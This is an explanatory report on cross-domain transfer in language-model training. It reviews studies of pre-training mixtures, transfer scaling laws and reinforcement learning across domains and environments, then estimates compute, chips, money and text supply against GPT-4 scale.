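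Mathematics data was also associated with faster progress on programming, and code combined with mathematics or science was worth more than the two separately. Books and encyclopedias had negative coefficients for programming, which Hamidieh and colleagues call interference. A negative coefficient means that a token from a book lowers the loss more slowly than the baseline rate, not that it makes the model worse at programming. The token still takes up space that better data could fill. Mathematics and books also seemed to do worse in combination than their separate effects would predict.

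As the team notes, these are associations between finished models. The coefficients don't measure exactly how much data from one domain can replace data from another. On HumanEval, a programming test, the coefficient for mathematics is almost three times as large as the one for code, but replacing all of a model's code with mathematics would be a poor way to prepare it for the test.

To test their law, Hamidieh and colleagues trained new models, with 30 million and 150 million parameters, on the mixtures it rated best and worst for three benchmarks. The best mixture beat the worst in all six comparisons. But at 30 million parameters, an even mixture beat the one rated best for following instructions, and at 150 million, it lost to the one rated worst for school mathematics. The mixture rated best for programming was heavy in code, so its success is weak evidence of transfer.

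Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) estimates how much each type of scan helps with each other type, then uses those estimates to divide a training budget. Scan types that gain little from the others get more training data of their own. At one budget, the average loss was 44% lower than when the same method ignored transfer. A developer with a limited budget for collecting data could apply the same rule to text, once someone has measured the transfer.

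### Carrying a law to a new domain

Measuring transfer takes many training runs, so it would help to predict a new domain's scaling law from an old one. Han, Saria and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Meta-Scaling Laws* with web text and hospital discharge notes. They wanted to forecast how models trained on the notes would improve with size and data, not to test whether web text makes a model better at reading the notes.

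They treat the notes as web text that has lost information, and write ρ for the share that survives. The law is:

L = A/N^α + (B/D^β) × ρ^(−ν) + E + κ × (1 − ρ)^μ

If ρ is 1, this is the standard law. A lower ρ makes each token less useful and raises the floor. Han and colleagues estimated ρ by checking how much better the notes compress than web text does in an ordinary file-compression program, which gave 0.54. With the constants from web text, the predicted floor is:

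2.80 + 2.61 × (1 − 0.54) ≈ 4.00

The measured floor was 4.41, which is 0.41 above the estimate. Two earlier methods were further off, predicting about 3.4 and 3.5, but an error of 0.41 is still large. It means the best possible model would give the right token about a third less probability than forecast. The estimate also depends on how one measures ρ. Using vocabulary size instead of compression gives a ρ of 0.71 and a predicted floor of 3.56.

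The data exponent hardly changed between web text (0.33) and the notes (0.325). Han and colleagues emphasize that their method predicted the exponent for the notes to within 3%, at 0.321, but reusing the web-text exponent would have worked about as well.

They consider the method increasingly tenuous for domains as far apart as ordinary text and computer code. That makes it doubtful for the pair that research on transfer laws began with, and for most of the cases where a forecast would be most useful.

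### Distance from GPT-4 scale

All of these experiments are far smaller than GPT-4. The 6ND rule gives the following for the largest runs whose size and token count are known:

| Work | Largest run | FLOP | GPT-4 scale is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamidieh and colleagues, mixture test | 150 million parameters, 5 billion tokens | 4.5e18 | 4.4 million times |
| Han and colleagues | 657 million parameters, 10 billion tokens (one pass) | 3.9e19 | 500,000 times |
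| Barnett | 2.8 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 5.0e21 | 4,000 times |
| Shukor and colleagues, text only | 7 billion parameters, 150 billion tokens | 6.3e21 | 3,200 times |

The largest model in *ATLAS* has 8 billion parameters, and the largest in the Rust experiment has 7 billion. A model of either size would have to train on more than 400 trillion tokens to reach GPT-4 scale in training compute.

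*PTPP-Aware Adaptation Scaling Laws* (2025) comes closer to GPT-4 scale. Its largest model has 8.1 billion parameters and trained on 279 tokens per parameter of English and Arabic before adapting to French. That took about 1.1e23 FLOP, 180 times less than GPT-4 scale. The paper compares three formulas for the effect of pre-training. In the first, more pre-training lowers the floor on the target loss. In the second, it changes how quickly target data reduces that loss. The third combines both effects. The choice of formula matters little within the range of an experiment but can matter a great deal after a 180-fold extrapolation.

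### Examples from another domain

Researchers can get closer to GPT-4 scale by using models that are already trained, because someone else has paid for the pre-training. In *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) put worked examples from one domain into the prompt and then asked questions from another. They tested models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters on five sets of logic problems and one set of school mathematics problems.

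Only models with at least 12 billion parameters benefited reliably from examples from a different dataset. The results below are for Google's Gemma 3, which was tested on deduction puzzles and given examples from a dataset that asks for proofs from stated rules.

| Model size | Accuracy without examples | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 60.7% | 61.0% |
| 12 billion | 73.0% | 78.3% |
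| 27 billion | 77.7% | 90.0% |

Small models could also get much worse. On another logic test, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 93.0% to 65.4% when the researchers used examples of deduction puzzles chosen by matching words. The same method slightly improved the largest Gemma model's accuracy.

Liu and colleagues think the examples help by supplying a missing step in the model's reasoning, and that the unfamiliar subject matter distracts small models. If so, the examples bring out an ability the model already has. The benefit also depended on which domain the examples came from. Mathematics examples raised the largest Gemma model's score on the deduction puzzles by 7 to 12 points, while logic examples barely changed its mathematics score, though the model already solved 93% of the mathematics problems and had little room to improve.

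Google has reported training the three Gemma models on 4, 12 and 14 trillion tokens, so their training took roughly 1e23, 9e23 and 2.3e24 FLOP. The benefit therefore becomes reliable at less than a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute, at least in this family. The larger models were also trained on more data, so it is unclear whether size or data made the difference. The domains are also similar, since most of the problems involve drawing conclusions from a short list of statements. A model that passes this threshold may still gain nothing from examples in a field that requires different reasoning.

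## Whether reinforcement learning in some domains improves others

When a model learns by predicting text, general data can replace some of the data from the target domain. RL might transfer more widely, because a model that practices mathematics problems also practices checking its work and trying another approach after a mistake. If those habits carry over, a lab can run RL in a few domains with cheap, reliable graders and expect improvements in law or medicine.

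Published results conflict, sometimes about whether RL in one domain helps or harms the others. Much of the conflict seems to come from differences between the starting models. RL in almost any domain helps a model that hasn't yet learned to reason step by step and present its answer clearly. Once a model can do both, the gains in distant domains shrink to a few points or disappear.

### Eighteen models before and after RL

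Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, tested 18 open models before and after RL on 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming and "knowledge-intensive" reasoning (medicine, law, finance and checking statements against tables). The models have 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, and their developers had disclosed the RL training data, so the team could tell which domains each model's RL had covered. On average, RL raised accuracy by 2.87 percentage points in those domains and lowered it by 3.19 points in the others.

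Results varied widely around these averages. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in the domains they were trained in. Two models in the Absolute Zero Reasoner family gained 30 and 25 points in programming, and without them the average change in trained domains is a loss of 0.2 points. Outside the trained domains, three models lost more than 20 points each, and the other 15 gained 1.3 points on average. The median change is still modestly better in the trained domains, with a gain of 1.7 points compared with a loss of 2.5 points outside them.

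Many of the extreme results probably reflect answer format more than skill. An automatic grader marks a correct answer wrong if the model writes it in a form the grader can't recognize. Before RL, the 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero model scored 0.5% on MBPP, a set of simple Python problems, while the 3-billion-parameter version scored 67.3%. After RL, the larger model scored 76.8%. It is unlikely to have started out so much worse at Python than the smaller one, so during RL it probably learned mainly how to present its code.

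Answer format can also make a model appear to lose skill. Skywork-o1, a model trained on mathematics and code, fell from 64.2% to 7.1% on a benchmark where the task is to judge whether a statement agrees with a table. Guessing would get about half of those questions right, so the grader probably couldn't parse most of the model's answers.

### One model, three domains

Finished models also differ in training method, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the domain. To isolate it, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of one model with the same algorithm and settings, each on 40,000 problems from a different domain. The starting model had 1.5 billion parameters, and DeepSeek had already fine-tuned it on worked solutions from R1.

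None of the three copies improved significantly outside its own domain. The ones trained on mathematics and on code got significantly worse there. Scores on some of the benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | Before RL | After mathematics | After code | After general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.7% | 78.9% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 17.5% | 20.3% | 15.8% | 18.3% |
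| BigCodeBench (programming) | 11.2% | 10.9% | 25.3% | 10.0% |
| LegalBench (law) | 58.6% | 58.5% | 59.1% | 58.4% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 26.1% | 23.3% | 22.2% | 22.1% |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0% | 44.7% | 47.2% | 41.4% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that training on mathematics and training on code help each other but do not help with law, finance or medicine. Their results support the second claim well. Legal scores hardly changed, medical scores fell slightly, and finance scores fell by 5 to 11 points. Even training on general-knowledge problems didn't help in these fields, although the model's score on its training problems rose by 71%.

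The evidence for the first half is weaker. In the controlled experiment, mathematics training improved most of the programming scores, but code training did little for mathematics and lowered the school mathematics score. Among the 18 existing models, those trained on code gained an average of 15.4 points in mathematics, but that average includes the Absolute Zero models, whose starting scores are suspect.

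Hu and colleagues think transfer depends on whether two domains call for the same kind of reasoning. To measure this, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 of the test problems and GPT-4o label each step by type, such as planning, calculating or checking. They then calculated how much the mix of steps differed between domains, with zero meaning no difference. The difference was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and the knowledge tasks, and 0.69 between code and the knowledge tasks. Three pairs of domains are too few to establish a rule, but a lab could calculate this number before any training.

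Longer training in one domain didn't help the others either. After 100 steps of RL on mathematics, the model had gained 1.7 points in mathematics and lost 0.3 elsewhere. After 1,200 steps, it had gained 4.7 and lost 1.5.

### From games to algebra

Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Gym*, found much more transfer. Reasoning Gym is a library of more than 100 programs that generate problems and check the answers, so a model never runs out of new ones. The team trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter model from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, on one category of problem each. They then tested the copies on categories that had been left out:

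| Trained on | Tested on | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Algebra | 23.8% | 45.6% |
| Algorithms | Algebra | 23.8% | 52.9% |
| Algorithms | Geometry | 0.8% | 23.2% |
| Logic | Graph problems | 19.8% | 28.9% |
| Logic | Games | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Games | Abstract grid puzzles | 6.5% | 4.3% |

Training on games raised the algebra score by 21.8 points, yet the model made little progress on the games. Its training score leveled off early, and in a separate experiment, a model trained on other games scored only 3.3% on a game it had not practiced. A model that has barely learned to play can't have transferred much game skill to algebra. It more likely learned something that all the tasks share, such as reasoning at length before answering, or putting the answer where the grader can extract it. The scores in the table give no credit for format, but the grader still has to extract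 the answer.

The gains were smaller on tests from outside Reasoning Gym. After RL on its algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems, the Qwen model gained 9.7 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, but a Llama model of similar size gained only 1.1. On GSM8K, both gained 0.5 points, which is within the margin of error. These tests also required much less transfer than going from games to algebra, since the models were both trained and tested on mathematics.

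### What the starting model already knows

Some skills improve whichever domain a model trains on, but others hardly improve without direct training. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) showed this with six domains in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They trained Qwen models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time, and then on all 18,000 together.

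Scores in mathematics, code and science rose after RL in other domains. Scores on logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation" (working out what a program does without running it) rose only with training data from the same domain. The pattern was much the same at both model sizes. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pre-training included a lot of mathematics, code and science, so RL in any domain brings out what the model already knows about them. They suggest that the model has to learn something new in less familiar domains.

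This is a hypothesis, because the paper did not measure what was in the pre-training data, but other evidence fits it. The paper cites experiments in which Qwen models got better at mathematics even when the rewards were random, an effect that was much weaker in other model families. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the Qwen models must already have had the skill.

Even in the familiar domains, RL on other subjects improved scores on simple tests much more than on harder tests such as AIME and LiveCodeBench. Training on harder problems didn't solve this. When Cheng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on difficult mathematics problems instead of a mixture, it scored 21.7% instead of 15.8% on AIME, but 73.1% instead of 82.3% on the programming test HumanEval.

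Their method may also slightly overstate transfer. For each run, they chose the saved copy of the model with the best average score across all the test tasks, which favors copies that did well outside the trained domain.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, found a similar split in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that had gone through pre-training only. They used 5,000 problems from each of four domains. The gains, in percentage points, were:

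| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Logic training improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did. The logic problems were "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. These puzzles contain almost no mathematics. Mathematics training added 9 points in logic, compared with 77 from logic training.

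On GPQA, a science test, RL on mathematics raised the model's score from around 10% to 19.6%. Each question has four choices, so guessing would score about 25%. A model that scores below that is probably failing to give a readable answer to many questions, and RL on mathematics may simply have made such failures less common.

Differences between the starting models could therefore explain most of the conflict between *Reasoning Gym* and *Breaking Barriers*. Yang and colleagues' model began at about 40% on MATH-500, a selection of 500 competition problems. The model in Hu and colleagues' main experiment had already learned to reason from R1's solutions and began at 84%, so it had little of this easy improvement left to make. When Hu and colleagues repeated their mathematics training with a Llama model that began at 44%, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points elsewhere, both statistically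 significant.

The tests also differ. Stojanovski and colleagues mostly tested their models on other problems from their own library, while Hu and colleagues used law, medicine and finance questions from unrelated sources. The results for the R1-trained model are probably the better guide to frontier models, because frontier models have already learned to reason and to present their answers.

Differences of a few points are weak evidence in any of these experiments. Hu and colleagues list two models that each made one pass through the mathematics problems, but one scored 87.1% on MATH-500 and the other 72.6%. Yang and colleagues report 66.3% for their mathematics-trained model in the training logs but 82.8% in the later comparison of training orders.

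### The order of training

RL in a new domain can also damage a skill that the model learned earlier. Yang and colleagues tested this by training the same model on two domains in both orders:

| Training | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Only the domain tested | 82.8% | 38.3% |
| Mathematics, then science | 83.3% | 40.8% |
| Science, then mathematics | 77.8% | 25.4% |

Mathematics training raised the science score by 2.5 points when it came before science training and lowered it by 12.9 points when it came after. Developers of open models train on domains in different orders, which is another reason to expect comparisons of finished models to disagree.

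With three domains, the order made an even larger difference. Training on logic, then mathematics, then science gave an average score of 69% across the three, while the reverse order gave 56%. Mixing all three from the start gave 72%, although the mathematics score was about 4 points lower than with the better order.

Cheng and colleagues also found that training on a mixture of domains did at least as well as training on each domain separately, though the mixture contained six times as many problems in total. Mixing is therefore a sensible default for a lab that has data for every domain it cares about. The result provides little evidence about transfer, because the model was trained on every domain in the test.

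### Whether more environments increase transfer

To test Barnett and colleagues' prediction about thousands of environments, researchers would have to vary only the number of environments and measure performance on tasks unlike any of them.

The closest experiment, from Meta, is in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*. Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 synthetic programming problems. In one version, all the problems came from a single environment, where the model writes a program that turns given inputs into given outputs. In the other, that environment and three more supplied 5,000 problems each. The tasks in the three added environments were to predict a program's output, to find an input that produces a given output, and to find an input that makes a program fail a test.

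- **Near the training tasks:** On LiveCodeBench, the model trained in four environments solved slightly fewer problems on its first try but more within ten tries.
- **Further away:** On MATH-500 and AIME, it did significantly better.

This is evidence that variety helps, since both models trained on the same number of problems. Adding more problems of the same kind helped much less. When Sancaktar and colleagues used 81,000 real programming-contest problems instead of 25,000, performance leveled off at about the same point.

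They also compared training a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on the 20,000 synthetic problems in four environments with training it on 25,000 real contest problems. The synthetic problems led to better mathematics scores and more programming problems solved within ten tries. The two sets differ in source and difficulty as well as variety, so it is less clear that variety caused the improvement. But the result shows that the benefit isn't limited to Qwen, whose mathematics scores rise easily.

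Even the "far" tests were fairly close to the training tasks. All four environments involve small Python programs, and predicting a program's output without running it is a lot like doing arithmetic. Mathematics is also the domain that gains most readily from RL in other domains. The experiment doesn't show that training on four programming environments would help with medicine, or that training on forty would produce larger gains.

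In *EnvFactory*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the number of environments over a wider range. Their system uses AI agents to build environments in which a model works with software tools, such as those of a shop or a travel service. They trained Qwen models with 1.7 billion, 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on sets of 50, 75 and 85 environments. Scores on BFCL, a test of calling software functions correctly over several turns, rose with each addition. They rose less from 75 to 85 environments than from 50 to 75, which Xu and colleagues read as diminishing returns. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the gain would have shrunk even if each environment had helped equally.

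To measure the effect of adding environments, Xu and colleagues used only BFCL, which tests the same skill that the environments train. Results for the full set of 85 environments suggest that the gains shrink on tasks less like the training. With RL alone, the 8-billion-parameter model gained 3.1 points on BFCL but lost 3.3 on τ²-Bench, in which a model handles customer service conversations. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 7.9 points on BFCL and lost half a point on τ²-Bench. Only the smallest model improved on both.

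The full method, which adds fine-tuning before RL, raised all three models' overall averages. But all three ended up worse at τ²-Bench's telecoms tasks, with the largest model falling from 21.9% to 13.2%. The benchmark also covers airlines and retail, and the seven categories of training environment include travel and commerce but not telecoms. Fine-tuning lowered the telecoms scores, and RL then recovered some of the loss.

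The number of environments is also a poor measure of their quality. Xu and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model that another team had trained on 526 environments. It averaged 28.7% across the benchmarks, slightly below the untrained model's 29.2%. Training on the 85 EnvFactory environments raised the average to 33.4%.

### Agents in unfamiliar environments

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, measured transfer between environments more directly. They trained Qwen models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters in one of five environments and tested them in the other four. For the larger model, the changes in percentage points were:

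| Trained in | Change there | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine) | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (crafting items in a text version of Minecraft) | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | +21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 41.5 points in the environments it had trained in and 3.4 points in unfamiliar ones, so about a twelfth of the gain carried over. The smaller model gained 3.3 points in unfamiliar environments. Transfer to different tasks in the same environment was far stronger. For example, training on only the easy WebShop tasks raised the larger model's score on the hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%.

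The averages also combine very different cases. Training on SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6% to 47.1%, because the model had learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole request into the search bar. Training on BabyAI cut the WebShop score to 10.3%. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the model had learned to depend on the list. If developers build thousands of environments that share a convenience like this, models trained on them could develop the same kind of dependence.

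Training in two environments, one after the other, sometimes improved performance in a third. Training on WebShop alone raised the larger model's TextCraft score by 7.1 points, while training on WebShop and then another environment raised it by 10 to 16. The second environment also added training, so the extra gain may not be due entirely to variety. In another case, adding BabyAI after TextCraft lowered the WebShop score from 38.3% to 23.0%. Order also mattered, as training on BabyAI and then SearchQA led to a TextCraft score 15.6 points higher than the reverse order did.

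Xi and colleagues also trained a model in all five environments at once, and it performed well in all of them. But they had no unfamiliar environment left to test it on.

### Thousands of self-made games

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gets much closer to the numbers that Barnett and colleagues have in mind. A single model writes small games as Python programs and learns to play them. It is rewarded for writing games that it can win only with a hint, which keeps the difficulty near the edge of its ability. It writes 24 new games every four rounds for 400 rounds, or about 2,400 in all.

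Liu and colleagues compared SPADE with RLVE, a fixed collection of 400 environments that people built by hand. They tested both on four categories of Reasoning Gym problems, which resemble the training games, and on four more distant tests: two years of AIME, GPQA and LiveCodeBench. Averaging each group of four separately gives these changes from the starting model, in percentage points:

| Qwen model | RLVE, near tests | RLVE, distant tests | SPADE, near tests | SPADE, distant tests |
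|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | +5.1 | +2.1 | +8.5 | +1.9 |
| 8 billion | +5.5 | +2.4 | +8.8 | +2.6 |
| 30 billion (3 billion active) | +8.0 | −2.4 | +13.2 | +2.9 |

In the largest model, RLVE's 400 hand-built environments improved performance on similar puzzles but harmed it on everything more distant. SPADE avoided this harm, but gained more than four times as much on the near tests as on the distant ones. In the two smaller models, SPADE did at most a fraction of a point better than RLVE on the distant tests, although it had six times as many environments.

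Some of SPADE's distant gains may also have come from material close to the tests. The model wrote its games after reading mathematics and science documents, and its largest distant gain was 5.4 points on GPQA, a science test. The documents made the games more varied, too. On a scale where 1 means every game is different, the games scored 0.68 with the documents and 0.04 without them. A lab that generated thousands of environments without such documents could end up with the variety of a few dozen.

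### Model size and RL compute

All the models in these experiments have 32 billion parameters or fewer, and most have fewer than 10 billion. Alibaba has reported pre-training the Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion tokens, which puts the 32-billion-parameter version at about 3.5e24 FLOP, a sixth of GPT-4 scale.

The RL runs were smaller still. Adding 2 FLOP per parameter for generating each token to the usual 6 for training on it gives a rough ceiling of 8 × parameters × attempts × the longest answer allowed. For two of the experiments, this comes to:

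- Yang and colleagues, one domain: 8 × 4e9 parameters × 600,000 attempts × 16,000 tokens ≈ 3e20 FLOP
- Cheng and colleagues, final 32-billion-parameter model: 8 × 3.2e10 parameters × 2.9 million attempts × 8,000 tokens ≈ 6e21 FLOP

GPT-4 scale is about 65,000 times the first figure and 3,300 times the second.

That final model is also the largest test here of training across many domains. Cheng and colleagues trained it on 92,000 problems from all six domains and compared it with models of the same size whose developers had used RL only on mathematics. It scored far higher on logic puzzles, which were part of its training. On two benchmarks outside the six domains, it scored 55.5% for following instructions, compared with 55.3% for the better math-only model, and 34.3% on LiveBench, a broad collection of questions, compared with 28.8%. The 7-billion-parameter version scored lower than a more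 narrowly trained model on both benchmarks, so broad training may help larger models more.

Other comparisons of model sizes are less encouraging. Hu and colleagues found no clear sign that larger models transfer better, and Xi and colleagues' two models gained almost the same amount in unfamiliar environments. Both comparisons cover a narrow range of sizes. Khatri and colleagues' RL runs were larger than any of these but did not test distant domains. It is not known whether the few points of distant transfer would grow with a thousand times as much RL, spread over many more kinds of task.

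## Whether enough compute and training material exists

A lab could easily find the compute to test transfer with a GPT-4-scale RL run, since the largest data center can now do about three such runs a day, but finding tasks to train the model on would be much harder.

### Compute

Lee's figure of 23 GPT-4-scale runs a month was for Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta data center in December 2025. At that rate, the site could complete about 70 runs in the 90 to 100 days OpenAI took to train GPT-4. Lee expected another Microsoft site, Fairwater Wisconsin, to have enough compute for over 225 runs a month by the end of 2027.

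Newer figures use H100 equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Epoch AI listed Fairwater Atlanta at 370,000 H100 equivalents for the period of Lee's calculation. Combined with that calculation, this means a million H100 equivalents can do about 62 GPT-4-scale runs a month. The last column applies that rate to other sites. The figures for Colossus 2 and Hyperion come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, and the rest come from the June list.

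| Site | Date | H100 equivalents | GPT-4-scale runs a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | December 2025 | 370,000 | 23 |
| SpaceXAI Colossus 2 | November 2026 | 1.5 million | 93 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | February 2027 (planned) | 890,000 | 55 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | November 2027 (planned) | 3.5 million | 220 |
| Meta Hyperion | January 2028 (planned) | 3.7 million | 230 |

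Colossus 2 has four times Atlanta's capacity, which fits Lee's forecast that it would have more than double by the end of 2026. The Wisconsin forecast looks doubtful, because the June list shows no stage there beyond 890,000. But two other sites should reach the capacity Lee forecast at about the same time.

The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year. Training compute for frontier language models has grown faster, at about 5-fold a year since 2020, so developers must also have trained for longer, used more of each site or spread runs across several sites. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build.

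The largest training run with a known size is Grok 4's, which Epoch AI puts at about 5e26 FLOP, or 25 times GPT-4 scale. There is little public data on newer models, and the trend is not smooth. GPT-5, for example, took less training compute than GPT-4.5. If growth of 5-fold a year continued after Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the largest run in November 2026 would be about 4e27 FLOP, or 200 times GPT-4 scale. Colossus 2 could complete a run of that size in a little over two months.

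Whether this is plentiful depends on which view of transfer is right. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, enough for about 1,200 GPT-4-scale runs a month. With all of those chips, the estimates based on the human brain would take:

- **Kokotajlo's mix of short and long tasks** (100,000 runs): about 7 years
- **Cotra's median for short horizons** (500,000 runs): about 33 years
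- **Cotra's median for medium horizons** (1.5 billion runs): about 100,000 years

Better algorithms since 2020 should shorten all three. But if a model had to learn mostly from tasks lasting hours or days, and needed as many of them as Cotra assumed, no planned data center would come close to supplying enough compute.

### Power, chips, memory and money

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first, at about 1,037 megawatts, compared with the roughly 800 megawatts San Diego uses on average. Colossus 2 has more computing power than New Carlisle but draws less electricity, at 946 megawatts. Newer chips do more computing with the same electricity, so the record for computing power doubles every seven months, while the record for electricity use doubles every ten.

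Developers still have to find places to build. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of US adults opposed AI data centers in their area. It also lists a capacity shortfall of 6,831 megawatts for PJM, a large US grid operator, which is more than six times New Carlisle's power. However, the map shows only eight contested, blocked or canceled projects, alongside 96 sites operating or under construction, so opposition hasn't stopped the build-out so far.

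Chip supply is a firmer limit. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, half the growth rate of training compute. Leading labs can expand faster than the supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, they will have about 80% of it within five years, and after that their compute can grow only about as fast as the total.

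Longer training runs have also helped increase training compute, but they may soon stop getting longer. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. It expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. If training time stopped growing, 5-fold annual growth in compute would drop to about 3.6-fold unless developers used more chips.

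AI companies also need chips to serve customers, which leaves fewer for training. In 2025, about half of OpenAI's compute went to running models for users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

Memory limits the size of a model more than the length of its training. All of a model's parameters have to fit in the fast memory attached to the chips, even those that most tokens never use. At two bytes each, GPT-4's reported 1.8 trillion parameters take up 3.6 terabytes, which would fill 45 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Training needs several times more memory, because the algorithm also stores how each parameter is changing. Memory matters for transfer because larger models gained more from pre-training in experiments by Hernandez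 and colleagues.

AI companies' capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3% of US GDP. Once the top labs use most of the world's chips, 4-fold annual growth would require that spending to more than double every year, even with chips getting cheaper. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a June analysis found that the largest cloud companies' capital spending was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. An August analysis of Anthropic found that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. These findings can both be right, because a lab can keep raising money for a year or two even if nobody could finance the same growth for ten years.

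None of this would prevent a GPT-4-scale experiment. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on compute in 2025, when it had about a million H100 equivalents on average, so it paid a little under $2 per hour for each. At 40% of peak speed, an H100 does about 1.4e18 FLOP an hour:

2e25 / 1.4e18 ≈ 14 million hours × $2 ≈ $28 million

### How long the text will last

In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate leaves out low-quality text and already allows for training on the same text several times, so further repetition would add little. They expect developers to use all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032 if trends continue. It would happen sooner if developers overtrain, which means training a small model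 on more text than is efficient because a small model is cheaper to run.

Known training sets are much smaller. NVIDIA used 9 trillion tokens for Nemotron-4, OpenAI reportedly used 13 trillion for GPT-4, and Alibaba used 18 trillion for Qwen2.5, or 6% of the central estimate. Developers of the latest frontier models don't publish the size of their training sets, but a rough calculation shows when they would run out. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a model makes the best use of compute with about 20 training tokens per parameter. For D tokens, that gives:

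training compute = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D²

With 300 trillion tokens, this comes to 2.7e28 FLOP, or about 1,350 times GPT-4 scale. If training compute grows 5-fold a year from Grok 4, the largest run would reach that level around the start of 2028. The date was August 2026 for the low end of the interval, 100 trillion tokens, and is mid-2029 for the high end.

When the text runs out depends on the ratio of tokens to parameters. Leaked figures for GPT-4 imply about 46 tokens per active parameter, counting the layers that every token uses. At that ratio, the 300 trillion tokens would run out at 1.2e28 FLOP, around the middle of 2027. But developers now put some of their training compute into RL, which uses hardly any of this text, so the text would last longer.

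General text is therefore plentiful for a model at GPT-4 scale but may soon be scarce for the largest models. This is a problem for the view that pre-training on abundant general text makes up for scarce text in each domain. If general text ran short, those domains would still lack data, and developers could no longer compensate by adding new general text.

### Repeated and synthetic text

A developer who runs out of new text can train on the old text again. The usual formula for loss treats every token as new, so it can't show when repetition stops helping. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 16 passes through the same web text. In its simplest form, their law is:

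L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

- U is the number of unique tokens.
- R is the number of extra passes after the first.
- P sets how much repetition hurts.

The first three terms are Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, with repeated tokens counted as if they were new. The last is a penalty for overfitting, in which a model memorizes particular passages instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere. The penalty grows with model size and shrinks as unique text increases. In a more detailed version of the law, which fits better, each extra pass does more damage than the one before.

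Under an earlier formula for repeated data, extra passes could stop helping but never do harm, so the formula favored smaller models and more passes. Lovelace and colleagues tested the difference by training the model that each formula rated best, with 500 million unique tokens and 2e19 FLOP. They compared the models by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Formula | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
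|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Earlier formula for repeated data | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

A developer with ample compute but limited text does better with a larger model and fewer passes over the text. Stronger weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters toward zero during training, also helps. At ten times the usual strength, it cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%.

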